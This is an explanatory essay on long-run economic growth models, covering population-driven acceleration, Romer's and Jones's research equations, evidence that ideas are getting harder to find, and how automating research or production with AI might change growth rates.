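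Garfinkel fitted population growth up to 1700 with an equation much like Roodman's and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, which means ordinary exponential growth. Roodman pointed out that any value above 0 still leads to an explosion, and that Garfinkel's post had mostly tested Kremer's stronger claim that B is 1. The range rules out Kremer's value for this period, but the data before 1700 are consistent with both exponential growth and an acceleration almost as strong as the one Roodman found.

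Garfinkel's alternative is that growth rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons particular to that time. Radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use to estimate how many people lived in a region, also suggest that the start of intensive farming brought sudden spurts of growth in different places at different times. Roodman's results lend some support to jumps. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than in at least 90% of simulations based on the years before. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

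In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the view that growth accelerated continuously. He argued that a model with several separate jumps has more numbers to adjust, so it will fit almost any history better, and that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with more reliable data. Garfinkel replied that the early part of this period was unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas had allowed the Old World to feed many more people, which could happen only once.

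Even if the jumps were real, forecasters could still expect another. The economist Robin Hanson treated history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and calculated that in the next phase the economy might double every few days or weeks. But he had very few past phases to work from, and Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that no more jumps are coming. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky judges that the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

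### Institutions

If growth came in jumps, something other than population may have caused them. In 1750, by Kremer's figures, China had 225 million people and Europe 140 million, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade had made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap. Labour-saving machines were therefore worth inventing in England, even if they might not have been profitable elsewhere. Garfinkel adds that countries today grow at very different rates for reasons that have little to do with population, and that growth can surge once a country removes an obstacle such as bad political institutions.

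Kremer agreed that institutions could matter more than population size in comparisons between countries or short periods. He expected their effects to average out over thousands of years, provided that they didn't change along with population. That condition is hard to check, because schools, banks and organised science all spread as the world's population grew. Large populations may have helped to create these institutions, in which case population still mattered indirectly. If institutions improved for other reasons, Kremer's line overstates the effect of population.

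### Falling birth rates

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the curve of world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population stopped following that curve long before that date. Roodman notes that its growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and later fell by half. According to United Nations figures he cites in his technical paper, women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s.

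In a fuller version of Kremer's model, a population can grow only so fast, even with plenty of food, while technology keeps accelerating as the number of people rises. Eventually technology grows faster than the population, and people become richer. Beyond a certain income they have fewer children, partly because time spent raising them costs more in lost wages, so advances in technology no longer speed up population growth.

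The link between people and ideas also weakened, at least in its simplest form. The world's population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, so technology should have advanced more than three times as fast. Growth in income per person had risen from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but Kremer was certain that it had not risen by even another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth. Either ideas must have become harder to find or something else held progress back.

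The general rule with λ and β can fit both periods. Assuming that technology now grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, Kremer calculated that λ would be 1.2 and β 0.6. A 1% advance in technology then makes further progress 0.6% harder. In the past it also brought 3% more people, who added about 3.6% to the rate of invention, so growth accelerated. Once extra output no longer led to extra people, advances in technology only made further progress harder. A λ above 1 means that each person is more inventive in a larger population, perhaps because people can specialise. Kremer got that value by assuming that his model held in both periods, so it is not independent evidence.

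Roodman's model also fits recent decades poorly. Since 1960, world output has fallen further and further below what the model predicts from earlier history. Starting from 2019, its median forecast for growth in 2020 was about 7%, more than twice the usual modern rate. An acceleration that lasted for thousands of years may have paused, or it may have ended when families became smaller, and the historical record isn't enough to tell which.

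### Counting minds

The people in these data differed from one another in ways that copies of an AI model might not. In Kremer's model, each person has an independent chance of inventing something. This is plausible for farmers in Peru and China, who grew different crops and had never heard of each other, so doubling the population roughly doubled the number of separate attempts.

A machine like the Duplicator, or a data centre running a million copies of one AI model, would add minds but not necessarily separate attempts at a problem, because the copies might all have the same idea and overlook the same alternative. There is no historical example of this. The evidence makes it likely that larger populations progressed faster when they lived mainly by hunting or farming and could learn from each other over long periods, but it gives no way to work out how many human inventors a million copies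 would be worth.

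## Why steady growth needs a growing number of researchers

Kremer argues that growth sped up for thousands of years because better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. The richest countries have since grown much more evenly. According to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, US output per person grew at a steady rate of about 2% a year, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Romer and Jones both explained this kind of growth by research, but in Romer's model a fixed number of researchers is enough to sustain it, while in Jones's the number has to keep growing.

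### Romer's model

Romer measured technology, A, by counting the designs for new products that people have invented. He assumed that researchers can draw on every earlier design:

new designs a year = δ × researchers × existing designs

δ is a number for how productive researchers are. Romer measured researchers by their education and training, not by counting heads, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Dividing both sides by the number of existing designs gives

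growth rate of A = δ × researchers

Suppose 100 researchers work in an economy with 1,000 designs, and δ is 0.0002. They produce 20 new designs a year, so the number of designs grows by 2%. When there are 2,000 designs, the same 100 people produce 40 a year, which is still 2%. With 200 researchers, growth would be 4% a year forever.

The same people produce more because they have more to build on. Romer compared an engineer of his own day with one who had the same schooling a century earlier. The later engineer could use everything others had worked out in between. Patents don't prevent this, because although the inventor of a "widget" can stop other firms from making it, anyone may read the patent and learn something that helps them design a "wodget".

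If Romer was right, anything that permanently increased the amount of research would permanently raise the growth rate. A government could do this by subsidising research. Two identical countries would also grow faster as one research community than in isolation.

This requires a researcher's output to rise exactly in proportion to the number of existing designs. Romer admitted that endless growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the assumption partly because it made the mathematics easier, and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He said that whether they were running out was an empirical question.

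### Jones's objection

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to American output per person since 1880 and extends the line to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

Over the same century, many things that were supposed to raise growth permanently increased, including schooling and trade. The most striking increase was in research, where the number of American scientists and engineers working in R&D rose more than fivefold after the early 1950s. According to Romer's equation, a fivefold rise should have raised growth from about 2% a year to about 10%.

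The growth figures are noisy, so the test is less precise than the 1929 forecast suggests. When Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, he could not rule out that the growth rate had risen by as much as 1.88 percentage points, but even that would only have doubled it. Some other countries grew faster after the Second World War than before it, which Jones attributed mainly to rebuilding. In Japan, for example, growth jumped after the war and then gradually declined.

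Romer's equation could still be right if something else had slowed growth by just enough to cancel the effect of the extra research, but Jones thought this would take an "astonishing coincidence". Other theorists accepted that he had found a real problem, though Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* gave a different explanation for the flat growth, which was that researchers were spread over more and more products.

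### The research equation

In a second article of 1995, which he summarises in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones modified Romer's model to fit the evidence. The result is the rule that Kremer borrowed for his population study, with researchers in place of the whole population. In the notation of Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, apart from the letters c and L, it is

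growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, divided by the level of technology raised to the power β.

Here L is the number of researchers and c is a constant that sets the overall speed. As in Kremer's version, λ stands for duplication and β for difficulty. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some of them are working on the same thing.

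Past discoveries can still help later researchers when β is positive. The table shows what happens when technology doubles and the number of researchers stays the same.

| β | Percentage growth a year | Amount added to A each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Doubles |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Rises by 41% |
| 1 | Halves | Unchanged |
| 3 | Falls to an eighth | Falls to a quarter |

If β is 0.5, researchers achieve more each year than their predecessors did, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate steady. They achieve less in absolute terms only when β is above 1. Many papers use φ, which is 1 − β, to describe the amount added.

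Romer's model is the case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. With a fixed number of researchers, growth stays constant only if β is exactly 0, and nothing about research seems to require that. If β is even slightly above 0, growth eventually fades away, and if it is slightly below 0, growth accelerates without limit.

### The steady state

The research equation can still produce a constant growth rate if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

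If the number of researchers grows by n% a year, L^λ grows by about λ × n% a year. If technology grows by g% a year, A^β grows by about β × g% a year. The two cancel when λ × n = β × g, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of researchers

The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research* and written r. Jones's rough figure for the American economy is 1/3, so if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by a third of that, or about 1.3%. If λ is 1 and β is 3, each year's 1.3% advance makes further progress about 4% harder, and the 4% increase in researchers offsets this. At that rate, technology doubles about every 53 years, while the number of researchers rises eightfold.

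The economy also tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster than 1.3% for a while, the difficulty of research rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty, and growth picks up.

Economists call this *semi-endogenous growth*. It is "endogenous" because progress comes from research, which is part of the model, but only "semi" because the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A research subsidy can make people permanently richer than they would have been, but unlike in Romer's model, it can't permanently raise the growth rate.

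Jones's model leaves out laboratories, equipment and everything else that research money buys. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) includes both capital and research spending, so that a richer economy spends more on research. Population growth still determines long-run growth in this model, although research spending can make growth a larger multiple of population growth. Saving more, or devoting more workers to research, changes the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

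They also found that the return to steady growth isn't guaranteed. If existing knowledge makes new ideas much harder to find, and old knowledge becomes obsolete, the economy can swing between periods of high and low innovation. They describe the numbers that produce the most complicated swings as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates for a real economy.

### A single tenfold increase

Suppose a government suddenly multiplies the number of researchers by ten, and the number then keeps growing by 4% a year, as before. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the growth rate of technology jumps at once from 1.3% to 13.3%. But the rapid progress also uses up the easier ideas.

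| Years after the increase | Growth rate of technology | Technology compared with no increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 1.00 times |
| 5 | 5.1% | 1.38 times |
| 10 | 3.4% | 1.58 times |
| 25 | 2.0% | 1.88 times |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.06 times |
| Long run | 1.3% | 2.15 times |

More than half of the extra growth is gone within five years. In the long run, technology is 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as advanced as it would have been, and it grows at the old rate. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. The gain is still large. At 4% a year, the number of researchers would have taken almost 60 years to rise tenfold by itself, so the government has in effect put technology almost 60 years ahead of where it would have been.

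How long the boost lasts depends heavily on β. Jones considered an economy growing at 2% a year whose long-run rate is 1%. If β is 3, growth takes about 14 years to fall halfway back to the long-run rate. If β is 0.2, roughly his figure for computer chips, it takes about 200 years. A one-off increase can therefore look much like a permanent one in a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly.

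A second tenfold increase in researchers would multiply technology by 2.15 again, and its effect on growth would fade in the same way. Making technology ten times as advanced would take three such increases, or a thousand times as many researchers. To hold growth at 13.3%, the number of researchers would have to grow by 40% every year, doubling about every two years. No government could keep that up by moving people out of other jobs.

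Growth could stay high only if progress itself increased the number of researchers, as it did in Kremer's farming societies until birth rates fell. In those societies, each 1% advance in technology was followed by a 3% increase in population. With λ at 1, that would have been just enough to keep growth steady if β was 3, and growth would have accelerated if β was lower.

### What has kept American growth up

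If population growth is the only lasting source of growth, its effect should be visible in the American figures. Jones roughly divided the 2% annual growth in output per person since 1950 into its sources, and population growth accounted for a small part of it.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents, as discrimination declined | 0.3 |
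| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

The last two rows together are the contribution of new ideas, 1 percentage point a year. Jones derived the split between them, rather than measuring it, by assuming that r is 1/3 and that the workforce grows by 1% a year. To produce 1% growth from ideas, the number of researchers then has to grow by 3% a year, so the share of workers in research must have risen by 2% a year. He calls the whole exercise "back of the envelope" and considers the figure for talent especially uncertain.

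Everything in the table except population growth has a limit. Time in school can't exceed a lifetime, and the share of people who work or do research can't exceed 100%. These changes are like the tenfold increase in researchers, but spread over decades. If they all stopped while the population continued to grow by 1% a year, output per person would grow by about 0.3% a year, doubling every 210 years instead of every 35.

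The number of researchers may not reach its limit for generations. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers in R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993, but to only a little more than 0.75%. If the share kept growing by 2% a year, it would take almost 250 years to include everyone. The supply of talented people would run out long before that, but many people with a talent for research have never had the chance to do it, particularly in China and India and among women.

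Education can make researchers more productive, but each generation has to start again from the beginning. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years of it more than doubles their productivity. For education to replace population growth, children whose parents had twice as much education would have to learn twice as much in every hour at school. Jones sees essentially no evidence that they do.

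Populations, by contrast, can keep growing by a constant percentage, because the number of births depends on the number of parents. In Jones's example, bacteria that double every twenty minutes would weigh as much as the Earth within two days if they had unlimited food. People, however, are increasingly choosing to have fewer children.

### When the population stops growing

Clancy illustrates the effect with an imaginary world in which everyone is an inventor. Each step of progress takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before. People make one step a century if the population doubles every century, but if it stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last.

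The research equation gives a similar result. The next table compares different growth rates for the number of researchers. In each case, technology starts out growing at 1.3% a year, λ is 1, β is 3, and today's level of technology is set to 1.

| Change in the number of researchers | Technology after 100 years | Technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | 3.79 | Grows 1.3% a year |
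| Grows 1% a year | 1.99 | Grows 0.3% a year |
| Stays the same | 1.71 | Grows ever more slowly |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.52 | Never exceeds 1.71 |
| Shrinks 2% a year | 1.40 | Never exceeds 1.44 |

With a constant number of researchers, technology takes 175 years to double and another 1,400 to double again. It can grow without limit, but each doubling takes much longer than the last.

A shrinking number of researchers does impose a ceiling. If the number falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to what today's researchers could do in 100 years. Technology still doesn't go backwards, because ideas are never lost in the research equation. The steady-state formula, which would give a growth rate of a third of −1%, therefore doesn't apply. The assumption that nobody forgets anything might be too hopeful for a very small population, as the dispute over Tasmania's lost tools suggests.

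In his 2022 article *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones examined what happens to growth if the population shrinks. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children each on average, which is too few to replace the population. If the whole world follows, its population may decline instead of levelling off. Most growth models had assumed a constant or growing population. If the population shrinks in the standard models, living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes. Jones also found that a society could become trapped on this path if it waited too long to adopt the best policies.

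The models don't imply that stagnation will come soon. If the population fell by 1% a year while the share of people in research rose by 2%, the number of researchers would still grow by about 1% a year. A rising share can delay stagnation for a long time, but not forever.

This is why artificial researchers seem so important to people who accept Jones's model. Unlike human researchers, they could multiply as output grew. However, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone might not be enough to make growth accelerate.

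## The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Jones first inferred that research was getting harder by comparing steady American growth with a rising number of scientists. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern within particular industries, products and firms, and reported finding it in every case they examined.

### Measuring research productivity

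They began by dividing growth into two parts:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth that one researcher produces in a year. If 100 researchers can raise maize yields by 2% a year, and it later takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

The economists counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college graduates. A firm that spends £10 million when graduates earn £50,000 has 200 effective researchers. If it later spends £30 million but graduates earn £100,000, it has 300. This method keeps pay rises from looking like extra research. It also includes equipment, so a £100,000 microscope bought when graduates earn £50,000 adds two effective researchers.

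By this measure, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

| Field | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | Years to halve | β | r |
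|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chips (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| US farming | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 19 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Maize, counting only seed research | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Maize, also counting crop protection | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 11 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Listed firms, measured by sales | Three decades | 11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
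| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 | – | – |

For drugs, the economists counted approvals of new medicines, which gave them no growth rate to calculate β. Research effort rose ninefold, but the number of approvals showed little trend until it rose in 2014 and 2015. Because counts treat minor and major drugs alike, the economists also compared falling death rates from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific papers about each disease.

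There was one exception. Research productivity in cotton growing rose if research on crop protection counted as part of the effort.

Graduate pay may also understate how much the cost of a good researcher rose, because the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) tests the effect by assuming that this cost rose one percentage point a year faster than graduate pay. Under that assumption, the economy's β falls from 3.1 to 2.5, and the figure for chips stays at 0.2.

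### How chips and crops can both be getting harder

β measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances, so

β = annual fall in research productivity ÷ annual growth of technology

For the whole economy, β is 5.1% divided by about 1.65%, or 3.1. For chips, it is 6.8% divided by about 35%, or 0.2. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, so r is 1 divided by β.

Keeping growth steady took more and more researchers, both in the economy as a whole and in computer chips. Research productivity fell at a similar rate in both, but chip density grew about twenty times as fast as the economy's technology. Each doubling of chip density therefore made further progress only about 15% harder, while each doubling of the economy's technology made it almost nine times as hard. Chip density doubled more than 20 times in 43 years, whereas the economy's technology took about 42 years to double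 once.

"Harder" here means that each researcher achieves a smaller percentage improvement. A chip researcher in 2014 still added well over 100,000 times as many transistors a year as one in 1971, because the smaller percentage applied to a far larger number. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* therefore asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. That benchmark is reasonable for testing Romer's model, in which a fixed number of researchers sustains constant percentage growth, and for comparing fields that measure progress in different units. A decline in percentage improvement per researcher doesn't imply that researchers have become less capable or that their discoveries matter less.

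### Why the finding cuts both ways

If research gets about 5% harder every year, the number of researchers has to double about every 14 years to keep growth steady. The number of AI systems doing research might grow that fast, but research would keep getting harder for them too.

Suppose the number of artificial researchers rises in step with the technology they are improving. With the economy's β of 3.1, each doubling of technology doubles the number of researchers but makes their work almost nine times as hard, so growth falls by about three quarters. With the β for chips, the work becomes only 15% harder, so growth rises by about three quarters with each doubling. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates of r for AI software are mostly near or above 1, although they rely on only a few years of data.

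These values of β come from data on human research, and part of the difficulty of finding new ideas may be specific to people. The economist Benjamin Jones found that as knowledge grew, inventors made their first invention later in life and worked in larger teams, presumably because they had more to learn. An AI system that can absorb a whole field might avoid that burden. Trammell and Korinek also cite a model in which progress comes from combining existing ideas. If people struggle partly because they can't keep many ideas in mind at once, larger AI systems might face a lower β.

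Using AI to lighten the burden on people could also backfire. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model AI that condenses existing knowledge for human researchers. The AI saves them effort but also filters out information that would have been valuable later. When researchers have a moderate amount of condensed knowledge, faster progress in AI makes them less productive, which the economists call an "AI trap". The model assumes that only people produce new ideas, so it treats AI as an assistant, not a replacement.

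### Whether the problem is ideas or growth

Bloom and colleagues used productivity growth as a proxy for the economy's new ideas. Productivity growth is the economic growth left after accounting for labour and capital, and estimates of it can vary widely. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of China between 1978 and 2004. One study found that productivity grew by 3.6% a year and another found roughly no growth, mainly because they used different figures for Chinese output.

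Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, using records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same overall pattern that Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. They fell among publicly traded companies, which many earlier studies relied on, but even those companies produced more breakthrough patents per dollar.

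Firms also seemed to get more from each increase in research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more typically obtained about 2.6% more patents; by the 2010s, it was about 4.8% more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that patents did not explain declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, and mention regulation and market structure among other influences on growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

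Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and unpatented ideas may have become scarcer. Their estimates also don't prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents. And more patents per researcher are compatible with a β between 0 and 1, in which case each researcher produces more designs as technology advances but raises the level of technology by a smaller percentage. If patents are a fair count of designs, the new figures are hard to reconcile with a β of 3.1, but a smaller positive β would still make growth depend on a rising number of researchers.

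If regulation stops good ideas from raising output, artificial researchers could keep making discoveries, but those discoveries would generate less money to pay for more researchers. Research that directly improves AI would be affected less, because a better algorithm makes artificial researchers cheaper whether or not the rest of the economy grows.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, offers another explanation. In American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, research became much more effective at raising a firm's own productivity. But new ideas also made rivals' technology obsolete faster, so the gains didn't last as long. A firm can then do well from its research while the economy gains much less. The paper covers only manufacturers, whose share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, according to Fort and colleagues.

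### What belongs on each side of the sum

Even if productivity growth is a good measure of technology, research may not have caused all of that growth. Workers may have moved to better-run firms, or employers may have stopped turning away talented women. Suppose technology appears to grow by 1.5% a year while the number of researchers grows by 4.5%, which makes r a third. If research caused only 1 percentage point of that 1.5%, r is about 0.22 and the loop is weaker.

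Other errors make r look too low. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that allows for the falling average ability of researchers and puts r at about 0.6. Counting research effort too narrowly can also make it appear to grow faster than it does, because a new specialism starts from almost nothing. For the same maize harvests, counting only seed research gives a β of 7.2, while including crop protection research gives 4.5.

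Spillovers, or ideas that one field borrows from another, are a particular problem for estimates about single technologies. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but did not know how to add up the relevant research, because better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. They reported the cases they trusted most, which was sensible, but those cases are not a random sample of technologies.

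The r of 5 for chips assumes that all progress in chips came from chip research. If half of it came from optics, chemistry and other fields, chip research alone would have an r of about 2.5. That is still well above 1, but a loop that automated only chip research would run more slowly than an r of 5 implies, and might stall once it had used up the advances available from other fields.

Spillovers are less of a problem in figures for the whole economy, because the ideas one industry borrows usually come from research in another, which those figures also count. Ideas also cross borders, but Bloom and colleagues found a similar or larger decline in research productivity when they added researchers from other rich countries and from China and Russia. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models spillovers by letting progress in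 one sector make research in others more productive, so a field's own r is not enough to tell whether growth will accelerate.

### Difficulty or duplication

It is also hard to estimate λ and β separately from the historical figures, because steady growth is only enough to work out their ratio, r = λ/β. An r of 1/3 could mean that extra researchers are very useful but ideas quickly get harder to find (λ = 1, β = 3), or that extra researchers mostly get in each other's way and ideas get harder to find only slowly (λ = 0.1, β = 0.3).

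The two possibilities look alike while the number of researchers grows steadily, but differ if it suddenly jumps. The next table repeats the earlier example of a tenfold increase in researchers, for an economy where technology grows by 1.3% a year and the number of researchers by 4%.

| λ | β | Growth just after the increase | Technology after 10 years, compared with no increase | Technology in the long run, compared with no increase |
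|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13.3% | 1.58 times | 2.15 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.2% | 1.25 times | 2.15 times |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 1.03 times | 2.15 times |

All three economies eventually reach the same state, but with a λ of 0.1 hardly anything changes in the first decade. The size of r is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic the arrival of artificial researchers would be.

In principle, uneven growth makes it possible to estimate the two numbers separately. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this takes at least four measurements of technology even without random disturbances, and far more in practice. Progress often comes in sudden jumps. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Different assumptions about these random disturbances lead to substantially different estimates of λ, β and r. Often, no available measure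 of research effort explains progress much better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, so the data are probably too poor to settle the matter.

### If researchers spread out

Some economists reject the idea that the rising difficulty of finding ideas holds growth back. In their "fully endogenous" models, as in Romer's, a fixed population can sustain constant growth. They therefore need another explanation for why growth has stayed flat while the number of researchers has risen.

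Young's explanation was that a larger population develops more kinds of product. Suppose 100 researchers work on ten products, ten to each, and every product improves by 2% a year. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2% a year, though people gain from the wider choice. A million artificial researchers might likewise produce many new products without raising the growth rate for long.

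The evidence from maize and chips seems to contradict this, because research on a single product rose many times over without speeding up its improvement. Defenders can answer that individual products do run out of room for improvement, but that firms then replace them with new ones that can still be improved a lot. Growth across the economy could then stay constant with a fixed number of researchers per product, even though research on any particular product gets harder.

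But if more researchers per product meant faster improvement, this explanation would imply that a government could greatly increase growth by paying researchers to concentrate on fewer products. It would be surprising if nobody had noticed such an easy gain. Young avoided this problem by assuming that adding researchers to a product soon stops helping. In the extreme case, there is a maximum rate at which a product can improve, perhaps because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If the maximum were 3% a year and people had already reached 2%, automating research could add at most one percentage point.

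Trammell and Korinek point out that the ceiling might rise as technology improves, since artificial researchers may be easier to coordinate than people and better hardware may make coordination easier still. No one knows whether it would rise fast enough for growth to keep accelerating.

### If innovation destroys its own profits

In another family of models, the need for profit limits the pace of innovation. An innovator makes money only until someone comes up with something better. Suppose a new design costs £20 million to develop and earns £10 million a year. If rivals take ten years to overtake it, the firm makes a profit of £80 million. If they take one year, it loses £10 million, and a firm that expected this wouldn't develop the design. Innovation can't keep speeding up in these models, because each innovator's reward would shrink towards nothing.

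In many models of this kind, research already needs only capital and no researchers, so in effect machines do all of it. Growth in these models is still steady, because the time each firm needs to recover its costs limits innovation.

Partial automation could even slow growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which each technology takes two stages to develop. AI speeds up one stage, which leaves firms that invest in the other less time to profit from their work. Fewer firms then invest in that other stage, and overall growth falls.

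The obstacle would be weaker if AI also made research much cheaper. If the £20 million design cost only £1 million, a single year of sales would more than pay for it. The obstacle would also be weaker if the research were funded by a government, which doesn't need a profit, or by a company that owns both the old design and its replacement, which has less to fear from being overtaken. Faster growth is technically possible in these models, but private competition alone doesn't produce it.

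## Automating production, research or both

Production means making goods and providing services, which is what most ordinary jobs involve. Trammell and Korinek model how economic growth would change if machines took over production alone, research alone, or both. In their models, automating production alone is enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not be, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the number of artificial researchers can.

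### Machines that build machines

Machines today mostly need people to operate them, so adding machines without adding workers soon stops helping. Suppose robots could do every job in production, including building more robots. Each robot earns enough in a year to pay for half of another one, the owners reinvest 40% of that income, and 5% of the robots wear out each year. The number of robots then grows by 0.4 × 50% − 5%, or 15% a year. Output soon grows almost as fast, doubling about every five years even without new ideas.

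New ideas make growth accelerate. If people improve the robots until each one earns the price of a new robot every year, growth rises to 35%. If human researchers do all the work and technology keeps improving at its present 1.3% a year, that improvement would take about 53 years.

Land and other natural resources would slow this down, because robots can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek estimate that these resources receive less than 5% of income, so they expect the shortage to slow growth but not stop it. When technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%, and reinvestment then increases the number of machines, which raises output again. If 1% more machines adds a third of a per cent to output, roughly as it does today, these gains add up to 1.5%. If robots replace workers and 1% more machines adds 0.95%, the gains add up to 20%. Technological progress of 1.3% a year, which now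 supports growth of about 2%, would then support growth of about 26%.

Robots might be able to build other robots but not cut hair or look after children. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between robots and people in consumer services were exactly 1, and 1% more robots increased the output of those services by a third of a per cent, a robot population growing by 15% a year would raise consumption by 5% a year. If σ were below 1, the shortage of people would limit consumption.

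Firms might eventually automate production even if robots never improved. A robot that costs £200,000 a year is a poor replacement for a worker who costs £40,000. But if wages rise by 2% a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes cheaper after about 80 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably arrive at some point, provided someone can build machines that do all work at some price. Full automation therefore doesn't strictly require automated research, although it could take generations without it.

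### When only the researchers are artificial

Now suppose that machines can do all research but production still needs people. The research equation was

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is the number of researchers. If machines do the research, their number takes the place of L. People can buy more machines as output grows, so Trammell and Korinek assume that the number of machines rises in step with output. Output in turn is roughly A × the number of workers, because extra machines add little to production without people to work them. Substituting this into the equation, with L now standing for the whole workforce, gives

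growth rate of A = c × (A × L)^λ × A^(−β) = c × L^λ × A^(λ−β)

Technology now appears only once on the right-hand side, with the exponent λ − β. If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, better technology speeds up further progress, and growth is explosive even with a constant population. If λ is smaller than β, growth fades unless the population keeps growing.

For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated that r is about 1/3. A 1% advance in technology then allows 1% more artificial researchers but makes their work 3% harder. Automating research would still speed up growth, because the number of researchers would grow with technology as well as with population. If the population grows by n% a year, the steady growth rate of technology would rise from r × n to r × n/(1 − r), or from n/3 to n/2 when r is 1/3.

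The next table shows the result for a population growing by 1% a year.

| r | Growth of technology with human researchers | Growth of technology with artificial researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | Keeps accelerating |

The effect of automating research is therefore very sensitive to r. Raising r from 1/3 to 0.6, the estimate that allows for the falling average ability of human researchers, triples the steady growth rate under automation, but it remains far below 30% a year.

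### A temporary surge

These are long-run rates, and the early years could look very different. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' combined computing power had been doubling about every ten months.

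Suppose it keeps doing so for a decade, all the chips go to research, and the number of human researchers stays the same. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology becomes 5.8 times as advanced as today. At its ordinary rate of 1.3% a year, it would have improved by only about 14%. If only a tenth of the chips go to research, technology still becomes 2.7 times as advanced.

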